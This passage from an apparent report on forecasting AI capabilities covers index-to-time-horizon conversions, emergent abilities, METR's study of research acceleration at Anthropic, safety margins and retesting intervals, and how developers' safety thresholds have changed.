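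The ranking of the six methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six benchmarks involved an agent working through a long task, so the backtest gives little evidence about how well the methods forecast agents' performance a year ahead.

That was nevertheless the forecast they wanted to make. Developers no longer published training compute for most leading models, and many models lacked the scores needed for the common factor, so Pimpale and colleagues chose the route through Elo:

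1. Fit a straight line to the Elo ratings of record-setting models by release date, and extend it.
2. Run 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The scaffold gave them a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.
3. Fit an S-curve from Elo rating to benchmark score, using all the models.
4. Put the predicted Elo rating into the curve.

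They made one forecast for this simple scaffold and another that included the best published results. The choice of scaffold already made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in theirs and 62.2% in the best public one. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 represents an expert's score, they used METR's results.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best scaffold, January 2026 | Date for a high score (95% interval) |
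|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffold. With the simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues did not expect a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028.

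The best score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high. That is respectable for a forecast made roughly a year ahead, and the error is smaller than was typical in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for reasoning models. Some of the error may come from faulty tasks in the benchmark, which may have capped scores at 83.6%. The forecast used an S-curve with a maximum of 100%.

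The forecast of 54% for a simple scaffold was probably much too low. Checking it exactly would require running the newer models in the same scaffold. But in the survey of SWE-bench scaffolds, the lowest score for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2%, only 4.4 points below the highest. Pimpale and colleagues had in effect forecast a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds. Developers seem to have trained into the models much of what the scaffolds used to add, and a curve fitted to the older models couldn't account for this.

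Another weakness of Elo as a measure of planning is that it reflects which answers people prefer in conversation, so it can keep rising if a developer makes a model's answers more pleasant to read. Elo worked here because models that were better at conversation were usually also better at repairing software.

### From index points to hours

An index value means little to someone with a database to move, so forecasters often convert it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest to check the fit. With the horizon in minutes, the result is

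horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 on their scale, which gives exp(5.20) ≈ 181 minutes. The formula comes fairly close to METR's original estimates of the 50% horizon:

| Model | Ability | Horizon from the formula | METR's first suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 min | 5.4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
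| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

Ho and colleagues report that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons (*R*² = 0.85). The median for single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which looks more like METR's tasks than most of the others do, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average horizon.

Doubling the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 units of ability. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that fix Epoch AI's scale, are 20 index points apart on that scale and 0.68 or 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, depending on the version of Sonnet. One doubling therefore corresponds to between 4.5 and 5.5 index points, which agrees with the usual rule of thumb of five.

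Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the rule as a rough correspondence at the time of the index's launch and doesn't specify a success rate. Naam applies it to the 80% horizon, which is reasonable if all models share one slope. The main problem is then the starting value. Claude Opus 4.5 has an index of 149.6, and METR first estimated its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From there, the rule gives a model with an index of 166 an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 20 minutes. If the true starting value were 58 minutes, which a shared slope could give, the result would be 9 hours 20 minutes.

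For the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check. GPT-5 has an index of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. Astra is 16 points higher, which is 3.2 doublings, so its horizon should be

214 × 2^3.2 ≈ 1,970 minutes, or 33 hours.

Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, with an index of 155.6 and a horizon of 12 hours, the rule gives 51 hours. The second-hand figure for Astra was about a working week, or 40 hours, which lies between the two predictions. The rule did well here, but that doesn't establish the exact rate. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled with every 3.2 index points. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even if we treat GPT-5's horizon and both index values as exact, the true rate could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 11 points per doubling.

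Small differences in the number of index points per doubling matter more in longer forecasts. At 14 points a year, the index rises 28 points in two years. Over that time, horizons grow about 49-fold if each doubling takes five points, 128-fold if it takes four, and 25-fold if it takes six.

There is also no strong reason to expect the rate to stay the same. The models used to derive the formula had horizons of a few hours at most. Even within that range, equal gains in ability didn't always bring equal gains in task length, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people weeks could break the pattern too. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to an ability of 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4, which is 11 weeks if every hour of the day counts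 and 48 weeks at 40 hours each. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be calendar weeks of round-the-clock work, and reading them as working weeks would greatly understate the forecast.

METR now also uses an index, the MCI, which appears alongside the time horizons in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. An index can still distinguish models after the long tasks run out, as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard. But only people's times on long tasks can show whether a conversion from the index to hours still holds, so the conversion doesn't replace those tasks. For a single operation such as the migration, the company can avoid the conversion by fitting success in its own rehearsal directly to the index and adding each new model's result as it comes out.

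## Why abilities seem to jump, and whether a jump can be foreseen

Suppose the company rehearses its migration with each new generation of models, and the success rate goes from 8% to 22% and then to 61%. The rise to 61% may still fit the old trend, because an all-or-nothing score can shoot up while the underlying ability improves at a steady pace. A forecaster would move the trend line up if the ability itself had made a one-time jump, and make the line steeper if the ability had begun to improve faster for good.

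### Steady gains that look abrupt

Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) started the debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. In another test, models had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The first model to do better than guessing was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. If long operations behave like this, we can't use a score of zero today to predict how the next generation will do.

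Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the choice of score. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench used one of two scores, which required the model either to match the correct answer exactly or to give the correct option the highest probability. Neither gives credit for a near miss. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its accuracy on an *n*-digit answer is therefore roughly *p*ⁿ.

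They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, and the sudden rise became smooth. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, the small models were slightly better than chance. They also made abilities "emerge" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching might make gradual, compounding gains look like emergence.

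The company's three rehearsals fit this explanation. If the migration has 50 steps and an agent can't recover from a slip, the results follow from small, equal improvements in step reliability:

| Generation | Step reliability | Average steps before the first slip | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 18 | 8% |
| Second | 0.97 | 25 | 22% |
| Third | 0.99 | 39 | 61% |

After the second generation, a forecaster who extends the success rate in a straight line predicts 36% for the third. Extending step reliability in a straight line instead gives 0.99, which implies a success rate of 61%. If the error rate per step shrinks by the same proportion each time (5%, 3%, then 1.8%), the prediction is 40%. Measuring step reliability removes the apparent jump, but the forecast still depends on how the forecaster extends the trend, and two generations are too few to choose between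 these methods.

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Even after a thousand single-step attempts, the second generation's multi-step success rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

The third generation's gain is still real for the company, which needs the whole migration done. An agent that gets 48 steps right may still leave the billing program writing to the old server. Wei made a similar reply in 2023, that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, even if it earns partial credit. It makes sense to forecast the finer score and then convert that forecast into the score that matters.

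The choice of score also doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that give credit for near misses.

### A new kind of training

On the 360 planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5, four months later, solved 205. A plan is either valid or invalid, so compounding must account for some of this. We can allow for it roughly by taking logarithms of *P* = *p*ⁿ:

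ln *P* = *n* ln *p*.

Dividing one model's ln *P* by another's cancels *n*. For GPT-4.1, ln(20/360) = −2.89, and for GPT-5, ln(205/360) = −0.56, so the implied error rate per step fell about fivefold. This estimate is rough because the tasks differ greatly in length.

We can't tell from the earlier scores whether the fivefold fall in four months broke from the trend. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, which is compatible with any success rate up to about 1%, so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 could have been small or very large.

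Comparing models that share the same base gives clearer evidence. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and R1 kept up the running sum for far longer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning must have caused most of that difference. This training also changed what the model does before it answers, so earlier models that answered directly were a poor guide to R1's performance.

Epoch AI looked for the same break in broader measures. It fitted several kinds of curve to results since 2023 and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The new training gave reasoning models a higher starting point and made them improve two to three times as fast as the others.

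### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A step and a change of slope are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index rises by *b* points a year until a break at time *t*₀. After the break, its value is

*a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀),

where *c* is the size of the step and *d* is the increase in slope. The first model after the break shows only how far it lies above the old line, which is the sum of the last two terms. If it comes three months after the break and lies five points above the line, there may have been a step of five points or a slope steeper by 20 points a year. A second model, six months later, separates the two. After a step it would still be five points above the old line, but on the steeper slope it would be 15 points above.

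In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model of its kind. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues from Anthropic's own index scores that the company made six months' normal progress in two, a smaller gain than the title gives. The post discusses whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes Mythos's gain to the model's size. If ability rises with size as well as with time, a developer that trains an unusually large model gets a one-time gain. The commenter notes that Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's smaller Opus line, stayed on the old trend. If Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus to have improved faster too.

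That evidence is weaker than it looks, as the commenter partly acknowledges. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of Mythos, the larger model, a method called distillation. If so, the Opus line might have fallen below its old trend without Mythos. Faster research would also take time to improve a finished model, so the first release after Mythos may have come too early to show the effect.

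### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had much more information in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, and they published their findings on 5 November. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of algorithmic progress, and they conducted about 15 interviews.

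The main public result is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's overall estimate is a doubling, but it applies only to well-specified tasks.

The estimate had been rising as new models were added. Zvi notes that about six weeks earlier, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The one for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's value is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. According to Rodriguez, almost every version gave a speed-up of about two.

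METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast and the causes simply add up, then without its own AI, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They don't necessarily contradict a doubling for the company as a whole, though. If half of the research time went on work that AI made 12 times as fast, and the other half went on things it couldn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs, research would be

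1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast overall.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but the redactions also mean that the public has to take the central causal claim largely on trust, and METR concedes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

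#### A larger training run

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain. After allowing for that, Ord finds that the public scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute can grow at the same average rate over two years but in uneven steps, and a large step near the end of the period would make the recent slope look steeper.

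The unreleased models are evidence against a step with no change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart agrees that a step alone doesn't fit, but a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well.

The distinction greatly affects a forecast. The new trend on the chart is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. Each row below accounts for the same 29 points of progress since October 2025. The last column assumes that each five-point gain doubles the time horizon, which is roughly true on Epoch AI's index but may not be on Anthropic's scale.

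| Explanation of the past year | One-time step | Gain over the next year | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times as steep | none | 29 points | 56-fold |
| Step, then a slope 1.4 times as steep | 8 points | 21 points | 19-fold |
| Step only | 14 points | 15 points | 8-fold |

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index was the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, and was never METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's objection still applies to anyone who has only the public data.

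#### Catching up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best index score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because of an acceleration at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise roughly twice as fast. If the same cause reached Anthropic a year later, AI-driven research isn't needed to explain the change. Two successive doublings across the industry would have made its best score rise four times as fast as in early 2024, and that hasn't happened.

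The public scores support the last point. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best overall index score rose by 16 points, or about 15 a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI found for the whole period since September 2024. So in September 2026, forecasters predicting what the best available model would manage had little reason, from public models alone, to use a steeper line.

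But this doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration will stop once it has caught up. By nostalgebraist's own account, Anthropic now improves faster than OpenAI and has taken the lead. Rodriguez reports that METR also found a smaller speed-up when it compared Anthropic with other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, looked into the question using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

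If Anthropic's slope rose because reasoning training arrived late there, the slope should now stay roughly constant. If it rose because AI is speeding up the research, it should keep rising as the models improve, and other developers' progress should speed up again. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

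#### Other inputs and unreleased models

Higher spending, more staff or better data could also have raised the slope, as Imas and Garicano argue. METR accepts that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but thinks they can't explain why it lasted. Checking this claim requires knowing how those inputs grew after 2025, and Anthropic withheld that kind of detail.

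Including unreleased models also complicates the dating, because developers finish training a model some time before they release it. If a chart dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer ones would look ahead of the trend even if the pace of progress hadn't changed. At 15 points a year, a two-month difference would add 2.5 points, almost a fifth of the extra progress since October 2025. Any comparison with rivals should also include their unreleased models, but METR studied only Anthropic's.

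These uncertainties made it unclear whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold of two years of progress in one. The company said in August that it hadn't, and METR's calculation from the company's private numbers gave 1.97, according to Rodriguez. The interval extended several tenths on either side, so the true value could have been above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

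### Signs that come before a jump

People who followed this closely did not foresee the acceleration. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk full-time, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Methods for predicting a new ability exist, but they work best when the next model is a larger version of the current one.

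The way to foresee a jump that takes the least work is to use a finer score, such as the success rate on single steps. Suppose that an even earlier generation had a step reliability of 0.90 on the 50-step migration. It would complete the whole task about once in 194 attempts, so 20 rehearsals would probably all fail and give the company nothing to extrapolate from. A thousand attempts at single steps, about as much work as those 20 rehearsals, would narrow its reliability to between about 0.88 and 0.92. The implied success rate for the whole task is then 0.2% to 1.5%, which is imprecise but much more useful than zero. This estimate assumes that the steps are about equally hard. It would be much too high if the agent almost always got one step wrong, as with the difficult moves in Checker Jumping.

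Evaluators can also keep sampling until a rare success appears. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need about 3/*P* attempts, where *P* is the success rate. For the model above, that is about 580 rehearsals. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the rehearsals would cost about $97,000.

Sampling many answers per task is practical when the tasks are short. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers from small models until one passed, which let them measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. From these rates they predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code, before training it, and missed by 0.05%. They also found tasks on which improvement sped up as models grew, which the usual scaling formula couldn't fit. On such tasks,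 a forecast from that formula would be too low even with good measurements of rare successes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to heavy use of a single model. It estimates how likely each prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the prompts most likely to do so. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. This helps a developer anticipate rare failures after release, but it doesn't predict a new generation's abilities.

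Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the next generation directly in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They noticed that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that more examples move this point further back. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task on which current models do no better than guessing.
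2. Fine-tune models of several strengths, using a different number of examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find how strong a model has to be before its score rises above chance.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the strength at which an ordinary model should acquire the ability.

They tested the method on four benchmarks on which larger public models already did well, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Using only the small models, they could in some cases predict accurately whether models with up to four times the training compute would have the ability. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind leading models grew four to five times a year, so a forecast like this gives less than a year's warning.

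An older result from planning research fits the same pattern. GPT-3 solved about 20% of its Blocksworld test problems after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 later solved 35% of a similar set without fine-tuning. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and nobody had used the first result to predict the second.

The method would be hard to use on the company's migration because it needs many worked examples, and very few companies have records of hundreds of completed migrations. Fine-tuning on one company's records might also teach the agent where that company keeps its billing program, and knowing that isn't evidence that the agent can plan.

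A 2025 successor, *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* by Xu, Chen and colleagues, avoids fine-tuning. It groups test questions by how scores on them change with model size, forecasts only the groups that follow a regular pattern, and uses those forecasts to estimate the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was under two percentage points. But a jump would begin with the questions on which small models show no progress, and the method relies on the assumption that these will follow the others.

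None of these methods would have predicted the effect of reasoning training from the scores of models that hadn't received it. The developers could have seen it earlier by trying the new training on a small model and comparing the result with the same model without that training. METR's access to Anthropic included the company's forecasts for a future model, so developers do make such predictions. Outside forecasters usually learn of a new training method when the first model that uses it comes out.

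## Choosing when to test again and how much margin to leave

To decide when to act on a forecast of its models' abilities, a developer needs a threshold, meaning a level of ability that requires new safeguards, and an estimate of how long those safeguards take to prepare. The margin is the forecast time until the models reach the threshold, minus the preparation time. If the margin is negative, the safeguards will be late.

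### Working out the margin

Suppose a developer wants stronger protection against theft in place before its models reach a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. Its best model has a measured horizon of 40 hours. If *h* is the present horizon, *T* the threshold and *D* the doubling time, the time left is

*D* × log₂(*T*/*h*).

The threshold is four times the present horizon, so it is two doublings away. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that leaves 7.2 months. If the protection takes four months to build, the margin is 3.2 months.

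This margin disappears quickly if the inputs are wrong. Weak elicitation may have halved the measured horizon, in which case the true value is 80 hours and only one doubling remains. The horizon may also double faster, for example every 2.9 months, the shortest of METR's January estimates. The developer may also have an unreleased model three months ahead of the one it tested.

| Assumption | Months left | Margin |
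|---|---|---|
| Everything as measured | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| True horizon is twice the measured one | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Horizons double every 2.9 months | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| An unreleased model is three months ahead | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| All three together | −0.1 | −4.1 |

In the last row, the developer has already crossed the threshold without knowing it. All three assumptions are plausible, given how uncertain measured horizons are and how many unreleased models Anthropic had by October 2026.

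The margin also determines when to test again. In the first row, the developer has to start building within 3.2 months, so it needs its next result by then. If testing takes two weeks, the test has to begin within about 2.7 months, so testing every three months would be slightly too slow.

A developer that prefers a fixed schedule can set a trigger in advance. With three months between tests, two weeks of testing and four months of building, it needs 7.5 months' warning. Horizons grow 4.2-fold in that time, so it should start building once the measured horizon passes 38 hours. If the measurement might be only half the true value, it should start at 19 hours.

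### Early rules for retesting

Early safety policies tied retesting to effective compute, which measures the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 version called for new evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements made since the main training run. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

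If tests are repeated after a set increase in effective compute, they become more frequent when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year because compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. A fourfold increase then takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase 9.8 months. If progress became twice as fast, they would take 3.8 and 4.9 months. With an interval fixed in months, models would change more between tests.

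Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold. But in a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. In one field, it had relied on rough predictions instead. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and asked for informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's results.

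The same review found that the latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The longer interval therefore makes up for the additional growth between tests only if more thorough testing raises the measured horizon about 1.8-fold. Better elicitation can do that on some tests, but a developer could also run a quick test every month and a thorough one twice a year.

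### The rules in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining this. That determination could come some time after the risks increase.

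The policy's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest such progress it has seen over at least three generations of models. The second also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

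Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold that year, not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Under Anthropic's policy, expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so a forecast can be enough to cross the threshold. But the policy doesn't specify how confident the company has to be. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Given that interval, a developer that required near-certainty would conclude that it hadn't reached a doubling, while one that acted on a serious possibility would behave as if it had.

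OpenAI warned in its first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, that self-improving AI could produce gains that "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The 2025 revision defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

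A developer that acts on this standard introduces safeguards once its tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, even if they haven't shown that the model is dangerous. A less precise test therefore leads to earlier safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also have to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Between full evaluations, they have to run lighter ones at set points, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute. Signing is voluntary,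 but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### False alarms and missed jumps

Suppose the developer has finished building its protection against theft, but using it slows down the researchers. The developer can switch the protection on now or wait three and a half months for the next test result. Switching it on too early would lose some research time, but waiting too long could let someone steal a dangerous model, which the developer can't undo.

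Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed jump and *p* the probability that the models cross the threshold before the next result. Acting now has the lower expected cost if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed jump is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. The ratio of 20 is invented, and a real developer would find their own ratio hard to estimate.

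Whether the developer should act or wait then depends on the precision of the measurement. With the measured horizon of 40 hours, the threshold of 160 hours and the doubling time of 3.6 months, a 95% interval that extends a factor of two either way gives about a 2% chance of crossing the threshold within three and a half months, so the developer can wait. An interval that extends a factor of five either way gives about a 19% chance, so the developer should act. Both figures assume that errors in the logarithm of the horizon are normally distributed. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider still on the upper side, reaching 5.5 times the estimate.

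More expensive responses need stronger evidence. If pausing training cost ten times as much as switching on the protection, the developer should pause only when *p* is above one third. At 19%, it would switch on the protection and continue training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a graded response like this, with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate more and prepare faster, but would not automatically adopt stricter safeguards. The current policy says earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible for automated research too, but leaves them for later.

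Commercial pressure makes false alarms more damaging to a developer. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warn that the company's stock-market listing could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gives the example of holding back a very advanced model for a couple of months for extra tests. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may fail to identify which capabilities need restricting. Shareholders would see the cost of a delay immediately, but might never learn whether it had prevented any harm.

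The company with a database to move could lose its orders if it overestimates the agent, which is worse than having to wait or pay an engineer because it underestimated the agent. It should therefore base its decision on the lower end of the interval for the agent's ability, while a developer preparing safeguards should plan for the upper end. The company should also repeat its rehearsal whenever the model or the scaffold changes, even if the product's name stays the same.

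### Testing during training

A developer that waits until just before release to test a model learns too late about risks inside the company. Staff may have used the model for months by then, and someone could have stolen it. Tests during training could reveal the three-month lead in the worked example while the developer still has time to respond. They also add data points to the trend, so the developer can see a jump begin before the model is finished.

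However, a low score halfway through training is weak evidence that the finished model will score low, because much of a model's ability to carry out long tasks can come from reinforcement learning late in training. For example, a developer that had tested only DeepSeek-V3 would have had little warning of what R1 could do after further training. It makes sense to repeat the tests after each major stage of training, using the same scaffold each time.

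Evidence gathered at release can also be too thin to support a decision. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's (2026) review found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the absence of public reports since the model's release that it had automated a key field.

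The conclusion was probably right, but the company needed better evidence when it made the decision. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, along with other evidence that could serve as a leading indicator. It also pointed out that the argument had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation, and its autumn investigation then focused on that possibility.

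Outside evaluators can't run tests during training unless a developer gives them access. In its progress report for late 2025, METR planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models, using extrapolation as well as tests and information from the developers. These assessments don't depend on release dates, which is useful when the most capable models are often unreleased. But the developer still controls what the evaluators see and, in METR's work at Anthropic, what they can publish.

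### Thresholds that move

A threshold offers little protection if a developer can redefine it when its models get close, or declare that nobody can measure whether they have crossed it. Anthropic's record gives critics some support. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

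Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. If several companies are close together and at least one lacks strong safeguards, neither condition is met. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

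Anthropic has also reworded the threshold for automated research. In February 2026, it referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. In April, it clarified that this meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. In February, it had also said that ruling out its older threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

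Anthropic (2026) says that fixed thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results can't show that the risk is low, but they don't prove that it is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it introduced the relevant safeguards as a precaution in the meantime, but that the uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

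Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. A single company may also be unable to build some safeguards by itself. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that meeting its strongest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

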